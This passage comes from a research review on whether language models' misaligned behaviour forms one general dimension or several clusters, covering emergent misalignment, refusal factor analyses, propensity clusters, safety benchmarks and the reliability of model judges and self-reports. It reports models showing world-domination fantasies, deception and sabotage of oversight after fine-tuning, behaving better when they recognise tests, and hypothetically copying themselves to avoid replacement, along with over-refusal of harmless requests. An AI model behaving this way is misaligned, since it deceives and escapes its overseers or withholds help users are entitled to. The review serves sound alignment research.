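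These results fit several causes of misalignment better than one. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 produced different kinds of bad answer to the same question. One led to fantasies of world domination, another to rigid rules about how men and women should behave, and the third to calls for mass mobilisation. If all misalignment had a single cause, weakening the feature that best produced it should also have been the best way to remove it. But weakening the top feature in Gemma 2 or Qwen did not reliably restore good behaviour.

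The broad effect of fine-tuning is also puzzling, since a model could learn to write bad code without changing its other behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a proposed answer from Soligo and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning models on different bad data causes similar internal changes. They argue that general misalignment fits the training examples better than a narrow bad habit does and is more stable, so training tends to produce it.

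### Do models refuse all kinds of harm alike?

Emergent misalignment involves changes within a model. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared different models in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* and ran a factor analysis, as Digman had done with people. They sent 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages, to 61 versions of 16 models from five companies. The requests covered 18 kinds of harm, such as theft, weapons and discrimination. Another model judged whether each reply was safe.

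The researchers compared eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each successive factor explains, to see how many factors they needed. The first eigenvalue was 7.4 times the second. They had decided in advance to treat refusal as one-dimensional if this ratio was above 3. On a second set of requests, with 53 versions and 14 kinds of harm, the ratio was only 3.3, which they call "borderline". The ratio is about 1.6 for Cheung's pooled version of Digman's tables, but ratios tend to be higher when an analysis includes more variables.

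Models that refuse to help with theft usually refuse to help with weapons too. However, the sample is effectively smaller than 61, because most of the 61 versions are the same models with different randomness settings. Some versions of xAI's Grok also gave unsafe replies 28 percent of the time, while no version from another company exceeded 12 percent. A few models that are less cautious about everything can produce a large first factor by themselves.

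Zhang and colleagues conclude that models refuse different kinds of harmful requests through a shared mechanism. Their factor analysis can't establish this, because companies' training choices could also explain the result. A company that trains its models hard to refuse requests about theft probably does the same for requests about weapons. Refusals would then correlate across models even if each model used a separate mechanism for each subject.

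*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers looked for the weights that a model needs to write harmful answers once someone has tricked it out of refusing. Setting at most about one weight in 100,000 to zero made such answers much less harmful. Weights they identified from requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and for instructions on hurting people.

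Orgad and colleagues also tested whether removing weights before fine-tuning would reduce emergent misalignment. Removing the weights they had identified using one kind of bad advice often reduced the misalignment that another kind caused. But removing the weights for harmful answers did not prevent emergent misalignment. They could also impair refusal without impairing the writing of harmful answers, and vice versa. Refusal and emergent misalignment may therefore each be fairly uniform across subjects but have different causes.

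### Damage instead of a new character

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to answer a 30-item morality questionnaire ten times as each character. They tested four models before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on insecure code and after fine-tuning on secure code.

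The original GPT-4o chose either end of the six-point scale in 19 percent of its answers. This rose to 73 percent after training on insecure code and 48 percent after training on secure code. Training on insecure code also made the answers less consistent. In 109 of 3,000 cases, the same character's ten answers to one question differed by at least four points, compared with two cases after secure code and none in the original.

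On the Big Five Inventory, which several of the human studies used, the share of extreme answers rose from 30 to 60 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code but fell slightly after fine-tuning on secure code. The fine-tuned models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so they had not simply become worse at everything.

The hypothesis is compatible with a shift towards a darker character, and Costa and Vicente think both may happen. One of their results fits poorly with the idea that the model merely turns into a villain. The original models gave low ratings to caring for others and to fairness when told to play a toxic character, but most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, still rated these values highly.

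The evidence for damage is weaker in the model's activations. In one of the Qwen models, the researchers measured how many independent directions the activations for 1,000 characters varied along. At the last layer, this number was about 10 percent lower after training on insecure code than in the original model. Some of the drop also occurred after training on secure code, and over all the layers the two kinds of training differed by only half a percentage point. Training on secure code also caused much of the loss of consistency in the questionnaire answers.

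If the hypothesis is right, damage from harmful fine-tuning could partly cause a one-dimensional pattern, because a model that can no longer distinguish a stern character from a cruel one has fewer ways to vary. The pattern might then not hold for undamaged models.

### The parallel with a general factor of personality

A single dimension of good and bad behaviour in models would resemble the general factor of personality. Much of the general factor in people's self-ratings seems to be halo, the tendency to rate oneself well or badly on every trait, and nobody can raise or lower the factor to see which traits change with it. The evidence for models is better in this respect, because Wang and colleagues could raise or lower a feature in a language model, and several kinds of bad behaviour changed with it.

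But a cause that can change many behaviours at once isn't necessarily the reason those behaviours normally vary. Alcohol can make someone ruder, more careless and less calm all at once, but this doesn't show that sober people differ along one dimension. Most of the experiments also combined every kind of misaligned answer into one rate, which would be a single number however many separate tendencies produced those answers.

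*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) found that the spread of bad behaviour depends heavily on the training data. The researchers used the original model's activations to measure how far 822 questions were from the fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to more distant questions, with an average correlation of -.73 between distance and harmfulness. (The researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions, which probably makes the relation look stronger than it is for single questions.) When they instead told the original models to act evil, harmfulness had no consistent relation with distance. If fine-tuning had simply made the models adopt an evil character, their results should have looked more like those of the models told to act evil.

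Li and colleagues also tested whether different fine-tunes cause the same internal change. In the model Olmo, fine-tuning on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice caused similar changes (.77 on a scale from -1 to 1), but fine-tuning on insecure code caused a change unrelated to the medical one (-.04). Removing the medical model's own direction of change cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised them to 15.3 percent.

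This conflicts with a strong version of Soligo and colleagues' claim and is harder to reconcile with the toxic persona feature, which Wang and colleagues found active after training on insecure code and after training on bad advice. They studied GPT-4o, so the answer may differ between models.

Even in OpenAI's models, the behaviours did not always increase together. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but did not make it get more facts wrong. A model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight, yet it scored 0 percent on their main test of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models after training on 13 sets of bad data. It shows that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways, so the rate alone can't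 settle whether there is one dimension or several.

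## Does good-versus-bad variation in language models split into several clusters?

Psychologists look for clusters of traits by measuring many traits in many people. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, took a similar approach with language models. They made more than 200 versions of three models, each with one propensity pushed up or down, and measured how the other propensities changed. Their factor analysis found three clusters instead of a single good-versus-bad dimension, although some of their choices would have made a general factor hard to detect.

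### Raising one propensity at a time

Hunter and colleagues chose 24 propensities, some from human psychology, such as agreeableness and narcissism, and others from AI safety research, such as power-seeking and self-preservation. They tried to raise each one in up to four ways. The simplest was a system prompt, given before the conversation starts, that instructed the model to show the trait. The second was to put eight example answers before each question, and the third was to fine-tune the model on 50 such answers. The fourth was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several answers to each question, another model scored them for the trait, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

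The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version from before assistant training, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Only Qwen3.5-9B went through all four methods. For seven propensities, Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned each model in the opposite direction, for example to make it less honest instead of more honest.

Every altered version then answered at least 100 test questions for each propensity. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, rated how strongly each answer showed the propensity, from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of the 240 attempts to raise a propensity because they barely changed it. In the rest, the other propensities typically changed by about a quarter as much as the target did.

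### Three clusters

For the factor analysis, Hunter and colleagues kept the 19 propensities closest to human traits and treated each altered version of a model as a person. They had 89 altered versions of Qwen3.5-9B, 75 of its base model and 73 of Nemotron. They found three factors in each model. The table gives each factor a short name and shows its loadings averaged over the three models.

| Grandiosity | Care | Honesty |
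|---|---|---|
| Narcissism, .86 | Agreeableness, .88 | Honesty-humility, .92 |
| Claiming superintelligence, .85 | Caring about the user, .83 | Cooperation, .78 |
| Risk-taking, .83 | Punitiveness, -.68 | Rule-based ethics, .75 |
| Power-seeking, .81 | Caring about animals, .59 | |
| Sycophancy (flattering the user), .73 | Virtue ethics, .50 | |
| Claiming sentience, .54 | Spitefulness, -.44 | |
| Acquiring resources, .51 | Neuroticism, -.43 | |

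Two propensities did not load strongly on any factor. Utilitarian ethics loaded only -.29 on the honesty factor, and self-preservation's loadings were all .07 or smaller in absolute value.

The three factors together account for about half of the variance. The loadings in the table, including the two weak ones, already account for 47 percent, so most propensities must have only small loadings on the other two factors. A version that is unusually narcissistic is therefore likely to seek power, but not much more or less likely to be caring or honest.

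The factors were also similar across models. Hunter and colleagues compared each model's loadings with the average of the other two, using a measure on which 1 means the same pattern. Every factor scored at least .92, while 95 percent of factors from shuffled data scored below .58.

A factor describes which propensities go together over many runs, but single runs can depart from that pattern. Virtue ethics and spitefulness are at opposite ends of the care factor, yet fine-tuning the models to reason in terms of virtues made them more spiteful. Factor loadings also can't represent effects that are stronger in one direction, because a correlation is the same in both directions. For example, fine-tuning for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but fine-tuning for narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. Both figures are in standard deviations of scores on single questions, after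 a transformation that stretches the ends of the scale.

### How well do human correlations predict the side effects?

If language models learn their characters from human writing, training one propensity should affect the others much as the corresponding traits correlate in people. On this assumption, Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, to use a written summary of research on human traits to predict the side effects of fine-tuning. The predictions correlated .32 with the actual side effects, or .41 for the pairs of traits most strongly related in people.

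This result is modest, and Claude did about as well (.35) when Hunter and colleagues gave it no theory. The side effects were fairly regular, because the effects of the same fine-tuning on the other two models predicted them at .71. Human psychology was most useful for predicting changes in propensities such as narcissism and power-seeking, and it failed for self-preservation (-.14), which has no clear human counterpart.

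Training for cooperation was one of the worst failures to match the pattern seen in people. It lowered agreeableness and caring about the user by 0.52 each, raised punitiveness by 0.62, and made the models more willing to help when someone asked them to harm, sabotage or retaliate against a particular person or group (0.84). In people, cooperativeness goes with kindness, so the training should have made the models more agreeable and less willing to do harm.

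One possible reason is that a cooperative assistant goes along with whatever the user wants. But much of the change may have nothing to do with cooperation. Hunter and colleagues found that each model tended to change in characteristic ways whatever they trained it for, and they call this drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average fine-tuning run raised help with harmful requests by 0.56 and lowered caring about the user by 0.99. We can't simply subtract this drift from the cooperation figures, which are averages over three models, but cooperation training seems to have lowered caring no more than most other training did.

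Drift moved Qwen3.5-9B towards its base version. Across the 24 propensities, the direction of drift correlated .88 with the difference between the two models. Even fine-tuning on answers that Hunter and colleagues designed to teach no particular propensity lowered caring about the user by 0.34. Fine-tuning therefore seems to undo part of the training that made the model a good assistant, much as emergent misalignment does on a larger scale.

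### Could the analysis have missed a general factor?

Hunter and colleagues used an orthogonal rotation, which forces the three factors to be uncorrelated, so the analysis can't test for a general factor above them. Digman had the same problem with the Big Five.

The small secondary loadings are only weak evidence that the factors are unrelated. Suppose three factors correlate .30, and each propensity loads .8 on one of them. After an orthogonal rotation, each propensity would load about .78 on its own factor and .11 on each of the others. These loadings are close to what unrelated factors would produce, even though a general factor could account for 30 percent of the variance in each cluster.

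An oblique rotation of the same data would show whether the factors correlate. Hunter and colleagues have published their data, so this would be easy. The result wouldn't prove that a general factor exists, because three factors are too few to test for one.

The second obstacle is centring. Before the factor analysis, Hunter and colleagues subtracted the average change for each method from every run that used it. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model somewhat worse in every respect and system prompts do not. Without centring, the fine-tuned versions would be worse than the prompted ones on everything, which would help to produce a general factor. Centring removes this difference. That makes sense for finding out which propensities go together apart from the method, but drift may be just the kind of general decline that a good-versus-bad dimension would describe. (Only the average is lost. If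 some fine-tuning runs drifted further than others, that variation remained in the data.)

The number of factors is also uncertain. Hunter and colleagues kept only the factors that explained more variance than factors from random data would, which left three for both Qwen models and four for Nemotron. When they used only the runs that fine-tuned a model to raise a propensity, they found support for one or two. There were at most 18 such runs per model, too few to detect a weak factor, but the methods also differ in their effects. For example, the side effects of reinforcement learning correlated only .42 with those of fine-tuning. An earlier version of the study, with a somewhat different list of propensities, produced six factors.

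The close match between the three models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models were hardly independent. Two are versions of the same model, and all three were trained on the same example answers, most of which came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Claude's honest answers also tend to sound cooperative, every model trained on them will become both honest and cooperative. In a side experiment with an older Llama model, Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved its propensities towards those of the model that wrote the training answers, with a correlation of .90 for one source model and .71 for another. Training on new example answers would therefore be a better test than adding another model.

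Hunter and colleagues scored each example answer on every propensity and replaced questions that mixed several. This makes it less likely that the clusters come from mixed questions, but it could also have removed real overlap between propensities, which is DeYoung's complaint about the Mini-Markers.

The study ran each combination of model, method and propensity only once, so it could not measure how much the results vary by chance. Nearly all the scores came from one judge. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, rescored 1,200 answers, and its scores closely matched the first judge's (.92), though the two could share a bias.

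### Do the clusters resemble stability and plasticity?

Hunter and colleagues did not compare their factors with stability and plasticity. The matches in the following table are therefore an interpretation, and several are loose.

| Human trait | Closest propensity | Cluster and loading |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Agreeableness | Care, .88 |
| Agreeableness | Cooperation | Honesty, .78 |
| Emotional stability | Neuroticism (reversed) | Care, .43 |
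| Conscientiousness | Rule-based ethics | Honesty, .75 |
| Extraversion | Risk-taking | Grandiosity, .83 |
| Extraversion | Power-seeking | Grandiosity, .81 |
| Openness/intellect | None | |

If the stability factor applies to language models, agreeableness, emotional stability and conscientiousness should share a factor. Agreeableness and emotional stability do, but the evidence for emotional stability is weak. Half of the ten attempts to make a model more neurotic failed, and in one of the three models neuroticism loaded more strongly on a different factor.

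Conscientiousness fits less well. Its nearest equivalent in the factor analysis, rule-based ethics, falls on the honesty factor, not the care factor. A preference for following established procedures would have been a better match, but Hunter and colleagues left it out of the factor analysis because they considered it a reasoning style. Cooperation also falls on the honesty factor, although DeYoung's theory treats cooperation as the main function of agreeableness. If these matches are right, stability splits between the honesty and care factors.

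Plasticity can't be tested with these data, because nothing in the factor analysis measures openness. The grandiosity cluster somewhat resembles the bolder side of extraversion, but it is closer to the low end of self-restraint in Strus and Cieciuch's circle, which they describe as impulsive, reckless and domineering. Sycophancy fits neither description, since domineering people don't usually flatter.

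Another study, *The Assistant Axis* (2026), found something more like stability in how models internally represent characters and traits. The main dimension among the traits ran from "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" to "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter". This puts conscientiousness and emotional stability together, as Digman did. But the study interprets the dimension as closeness to the trained assistant. Methodicalness and calm may go together in models only because companies train assistants to have both.

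### Eight safety benchmarks

Hunter and colleagues changed a few models in many ways. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) instead compared models that companies had already released. It used eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with more than 5,000 questions in all. Its factor analysis covered the 134 models that had a valid score on every question.

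They first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, giving more weight to questions that separated the models well. "Ability" means a tendency to give answers that score well on the benchmark, such as refusing a harmful request. They then ran a factor analysis on the eight abilities, using an oblique rotation.

| Number of factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | Poor (RMSEA = .32) |
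| Two | 69% | Below the usual cutoff (CFI = .88) |
| Three | 77% | Above the usual cutoff (CFI = .97) |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the first factor refusal strictness. Three benchmarks of harmful requests are at one end of it, and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, is at the other. Ability on OR-Bench-Hard correlated between -.67 and -.77 with ability on two of the harmful-request benchmarks, so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

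This result counts against a single good-versus-bad dimension in a way that the three clusters do not. Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones are both good behaviour, but models that are better at one tend to be worse at the other. Averaging the two scores would hide this, and a company could raise its model's score on most of the benchmarks by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

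The second factor, truthfulness, was uncorrelated with refusal strictness (.01). If a general factor were the only link between them, at least one would load close to zero on it. The third factor, contextual harm, correlated .65 with refusal strictness, so those two might share a broader cause.

Truthfulness and contextual harm are each defined by only two benchmarks, a weakness they share with plasticity, which is defined by only two traits. The two contextual harm benchmarks correlate at .58, and they are also the only two of the eight scored by searching the answer for set phrases. The other six use trained models as judges. The contextual harm factor may therefore partly reflect the scoring method.

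Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are similarly cautious and treat as robust only the conclusion that there are at least two dimensions. When they analysed single questions instead of benchmark scores, adding a second dimension greatly improved their predictions for models they had held back. Adding a third improved them about half as much, and two dimensions scored better than three on one common criterion for choosing between statistical models.

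### Four dimensions inside three models

Clusters of behaviour might correspond to something inside a model. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (Cao, 2026) used system prompts to give three small models 15 different roles and traits. These included adversarial roles such as an "unfiltered AI", ordinary jobs such as a pediatrician, and personality traits based on the Big Five. In 9 to 18 percent of cases, depending on the model, adding one of these prompts changed whether the model refused a harmful request.

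Cao recorded each model's activations while it processed harmful requests and measured how far each prompt shifted them. Four dimensions captured 78, 79 and 77 percent of the variation among these shifts in the three models.

With so few prompts, four dimensions would capture about a third of the variation even if the shifts were equally large and unrelated. The actual figures are much higher, so the shifts have something in common. But Cao did not show that the four dimensions are four kinds of good or bad behaviour. Prompts of the same type tended to cause similar shifts, so one dimension might mostly separate jobs from personality traits. The analysis also removed the average shift, as Hunter and colleagues' centring did. Nobody knows whether harmless requests would give the same four dimensions.

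A training experiment gives better evidence that the dimensions matter for behaviour. Cao trained one of the models to cancel the shifts along only the four dimensions. The share of harmful requests on which a prompt changed the model's decision fell from 12.4 to 5.7 percent. Cancelling shifts along four random dimensions reduced it only to 8.5 percent.

Using an earlier version of their study, Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen model for each of 24 propensities in turn and compared the resulting changes in its activations. All 276 pairs of changes pointed at least slightly in the same direction, mainly because they shared a component that made up about half the size of each. After this component was removed, propensities with opposite effects on behaviour were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs. Of the six behavioural factors from that version, only empathy reappeared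 in the activations more clearly than chance would explain.

So the dimensions inside a model do not simply match the clusters in its behaviour. The shared component looks like an internal counterpart of drift, and is another reason to doubt that an analysis of centred data is complete.

### Why do the studies disagree?

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a single dimension. Petrova and Burden tested 24 released models from nine companies on 37 behaviours, such as resisting pressure to agree with a user's mistake. The first principal component explained 60 percent of the variance and the second only 8 percent. Thirty-six behaviours loaded positively on the first component. The exception was self-preservation, at -.11, which is too close to zero to mean much with 24 models. However, self-preservation also did not belong to any cluster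 in Hunter and colleagues' study.

Released models differ in who made them and how capable they are, and both differences can make good behaviours correlate. Suppose half of the variance in each of the 37 behaviours reflects a company's overall effort on safety, and the other half is specific to that behaviour. Every pair of behaviours would correlate .5, and the first component would explain (1 + 36 × .5) / 37, or 51 percent, of the variance. That is close to the actual figure, yet training a model to be more honest might not improve its other behaviours. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that developers who train for several goals at once could have produced their result.

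Capability matters too. In the 19 models for which Petrova and Burden had a measure of it, capability correlated .72 with the general factor, so it could account for about half of the factor's variance. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports a similar analysis of a small number of OpenAI models. With capability removed statistically, the first component explained 29 percent of the variance, compared with 15 to 21 percent expected by chance. The figure was about the same before the correction. Some shared variation therefore remains when one company made all the models, but much less than the 60 percent in Petrova and Burden's study. (The two studies used different tests, so other differences may also have contributed.)

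Altered versions of one model share a developer and starting capabilities, so the correlations across those versions depend on what the researchers did to the model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, researchers fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment and, for 12 of them, also on good answers to the same prompts. The versions trained on good answers showed almost no increase in misalignment. Pooling both kinds of version would probably produce a strong common dimension, because those trained on the harmful datasets would be worse on most behaviours. Comparing only versions with the same overall rate of misalignment would remove that dimension and leave the differences in how they misbehave. Hunter and colleagues trained for good, bad and neutral propensities and then subtracted the average change, so they were likely to find less of a common dimension.

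The choice of the 24 target propensities also shaped the clusters. Several of them involve an inflated view of the model itself or a desire for more power. Each run that raised one of these probably raised the others a little, which strengthened the correlations within the grandiosity cluster. With more propensities related to curiosity, the same procedure might have found a factor like plasticity.

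The choice of measures matters as much as the choice of models. Zhang and colleagues found one dominant dimension in refusals, but all their requests were harmful. They might have found the same conflict as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues if they had included harmless requests, which would have shown that their dimension was strictness and not goodness. Petrova and Burden's six categories of behaviour, which include honesty and accepting human oversight, also leave out refusing harmless requests.

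Questionnaires produce yet another set of clusters. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models 300 items about typical model behaviour, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers. The answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. All five were very reliable, but the models' scores correlated only .09 on average with human ratings of their behaviour. The five factors are therefore a poor guide to the structure of behaviour, even if they replicate.

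These results can be compatible. Among next year's models, the most honest may also be the safest, because the same companies put effort into both. But fine-tuning one of those models for honesty won't necessarily make it safer. Experiments that change one propensity at a time are a better guide to the effects of fine-tuning than comparisons between models. In Hunter and colleagues' data, the effects of such changes varied too much for a single score to predict.

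## What could serve as independent raters of a language model?

With people, a second rater helps because one rater's fondness for someone usually doesn't affect another rater's answers. Researchers have five main candidates for a similar check on a language model. Any two count as independent raters only if their errors are unrelated, and each could share errors with at least one other.

| Source of evidence | Errors it could share with another source |
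|---|---|
| The model's own questionnaire answers | A flattering picture of AI assistants, which a model acting as judge may also have learned |
| A second model acting as judge | Mistakes common to many models, and a liking for the same style of answer |
| Human raters | Stereotypes about which qualities go together, which models learn from human writing |
| Records of the model's actions | The judge's mistakes, if a model labels the actions |
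| Readings of the model's activations | Mistakes in the labels that researchers use to interpret them |

### The model's own answers

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave several models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes. GPT-4's neuroticism averaged 2.87 on a five-point scale when it answered one question at a time. The average fell to 2.02 when it answered 20 at a time, and its scores on the other four traits rose. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

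This probably happens because a model can recognize a personality test when it sees several of the questions together. GPT-4 could usually identify the test from five questions, and telling it about the test in advance changed its scores about as much as asking five questions at once.

This bias resembles halo because it moves all five traits towards the desirable end. It also varies between models. Asking ten questions at a time instead of one shifted GPT-4's scores by 1.06 standard deviations but Llama 2's by only 0.18. In a factor analysis of many models' answers, such differences would produce a general factor even if the models' real tendencies were unrelated.

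More recently, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with their actual behaviour on nine tests, each divided into situations. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, with academic subjects as the situations. The researchers then asked the model to predict its rate in each subject. Across all nine tests, the predictions correlated only .04 with the actual rates.

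Showing the model the exact test questions raised the correlation between its answers and its behaviour to .24. But answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the model's behaviour just as well (.28), and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did better (.35). The answers therefore seem to describe AI assistants in general. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering. On behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

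Contreras found a similar gap using questions written specifically for language models. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average. The human ratings were most reliable for guardedness, so noise in them is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) also raise a more basic objection to questionnaires in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. They argue that describing a situation to a model is very different from putting it in one. A questionnaire might ask whether a model would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. An agent (a model connected to software tools) would have to work out from many emails and files that someone planned to replace it, then carry out the copying step by step. They acknowledge that the evidence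 for their view is preliminary, but the weak correlations above are what they would expect.

### Models that described themselves as harmful

Self-descriptions sometimes match behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effects by training the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the models' answers for harmfulness and asked the models to rate themselves, for example as harmless or harmful. The table shows averages over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

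| Models | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia | .71 | .62 |
| After insecure code | .39 | .36 |
| Trivia models after retraining | .43 | .14 |
| Code models after retraining | .24 | .23 |

Across all 15 models, including the three originals, harmfulness and self-ratings correlated .79. This is compatible with the .04 that Blandfort and Pawar found, because their models had to predict small differences between situations, while the fine-tuned models differed so much that a crude self-description was enough to distinguish them.

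The self-ratings may also be another effect of the fine-tuning. If training on bad examples makes a model answer like a villain, as Marks and colleagues' persona account suggests, the model will probably also describe itself as a villain would. It could do this without knowing how it behaves.

The retrained trivia models show why this could be misleading. Their self-ratings fell almost to normal, but their answers were still fairly harmful, mainly in the two smaller sizes. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the repair more successful than it was. (The harmfulness scores have a weakness as well, because the judge was GPT-4.1 itself and could have the same blind spots as the models it judged.)

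### Halo in model judges

When a model scores several qualities of one answer, its overall judgment of the answer can affect every score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that model judges often confuse distinct qualities, such as fluency and relevance.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this confusion in 12 model judges that scored 977 Portuguese essays on five skills. A good essay tends to score well on all five, so the analysis first removed what a statistical model could explain by essay quality and judge harshness. If a judge has no halo, the remaining parts of its five scores should be unrelated. Their correlation averaged .26 and ranged from .15 to .49 across judges.

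These figures do not show that models are worse than people. On two sets of English essays, Sunkavalli compared model judges with trained human raters using the same scales. The model judges had a median of .19 on one set and .37 on the other, while the two human raters had .36 and .47 on the first set and .53 and .59 on the second. These values depend heavily on the analysis, since the same human raters had values between 0 and .26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the models. Sunkavalli considers the comparison between people and models unresolved.

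In a test of six cheaper judges, scoring each skill in a separate call, so that the judge could not see its other scores, reduced the median halo from .31 to .16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate scoring for the same reason. The remaining .16 probably comes from the essay itself, because elegant writing can raise the score in each of the five calls.

Hunter and colleagues used different test questions for each propensity, so their judge never scored two propensities from the same answer. This should reduce halo, although a model that always writes warmly could still score higher on both honesty and care. Contreras's judges scored all five qualities of each answer together, which made them more prone to halo.

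Differences in how harshly judges score can also look like halo. The harshest and most lenient of Sunkavalli's judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. If one judge scores every model, its harshness lowers all the scores equally and does not affect correlations. But Contreras did not let judges score models from their own developer, so different models had different sets of judges. A model with harsher judges could then look worse on every quality.

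### Do more judges help?

When two judges agree, as they did in Hunter and colleagues' study, they may simply share a bias. Shared errors are easiest to measure when each question has a right answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine model judges correlated .39 on average. The number of independent judges that would provide the same information is

9 / (1 + 8 × .39) = about 2.2

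Adding judges of the same kind would hardly help, because their errors have an average correlation of .39. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges (1 / .39).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that another set of ten judges gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The judges still shared errors when they came from different model families or had different styles of prompt. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixing families was not enough when all the judges had the same prompt.

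Judges can also share errors with the models they score. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and some judges significantly overrate models from their own developer.

A judge may even share a bias with a model's description of itself. Self-reports of what Contreras calls responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, correlated .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with human ratings of the same models. The judges' and humans' ratings correlated .59 with each other. If a single real quality explained all three correlations, self-reports and human ratings should correlate at least .31 (.53 × .59). With only 25 models, the difference between .18 and .31 could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat a judge's agreement with a model's self-report as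 confirmation that the self-report is accurate.

### Human raters

Language models may be less independent of one another than people are, because their mistakes seem to be more alike. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a study of advertisements inside chatbot answers, found that GPT-5's ratings matched the average person's about as well as two people's combined ratings did. Adding more people improved the match substantially, but adding more model judges improved it only a little.

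Human ratings of models are noisy, however. Contreras collected 906 ratings from 151 people, with a median of 37 ratings per model. The models' average scores had a reliability of only .31 to .62, depending on the quality being rated.

People can also have expectations about a model before they see its answers. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations reflect their expectations more than the model's performance. If someone has heard that a model is safe, they may also rate it as more honest and more caring. Hiding the model's name would reduce this problem but would not remove stereotypes, and a model judge may have learned the same ones from human writing.

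*Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) had several models rate another model's personality from its behaviour and found that their ratings matched human ratings better than the model's self-report did. This favours model judges over questionnaires, but the judges and humans may agree partly because they share stereotypes.

### Recorded actions

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, avoided questionnaires altogether. They collected 345,667 records of agents doing tasks such as programming and research, and analysed a sample of 27,803 from 80 models. From each record they calculated 318 features, such as how often the agent made a plan and how often it used the word "we". They kept the 79 features that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. Factor analysis reduced these to six factors:

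| Factor | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Planful | States a plan at almost every step |
| Deliberate | Analyses each result before acting |
| Talkative | Writes in full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" |
| Energetic | Writes things like "Great" and "let me check" |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "never" and "always" |

These factors describe working style. Even "responsible" isn't a moral judgment here, since an agent could say "please" often and still lie about its results. The study therefore can't show whether dishonest models are also cruel or power-hungry.

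Zhao and colleagues also could not have found a general factor, because they analysed actions and language separately and used an orthogonal rotation within each. The same approach might work for harmful actions, such as deleting files without permission, if they were common enough to measure reliably.

The factors were only weakly related to the models' own Big Five answers. Energetic writing correlated only .07 with self-reported extraversion. The strongest correlation between a factor and its closest Big Five trait was .20, in the wrong direction. Models that wrote more cooperatively described themselves as slightly less agreeable. In people, self-reported traits correlate about .30 with matching behaviour.

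Recorded actions are not fully independent of judges. An OpenAI model labelled the steps that Zhao and colleagues used for the first two factors, so its mistakes could affect both. The other four factors came from word counts, which need no judge.

All of the records came from benchmark tasks, which is another possible source of error. If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, every rater who sees the test will overrate the model. Better raters can't correct this, because the behaviour itself is unrepresentative.

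### Activations

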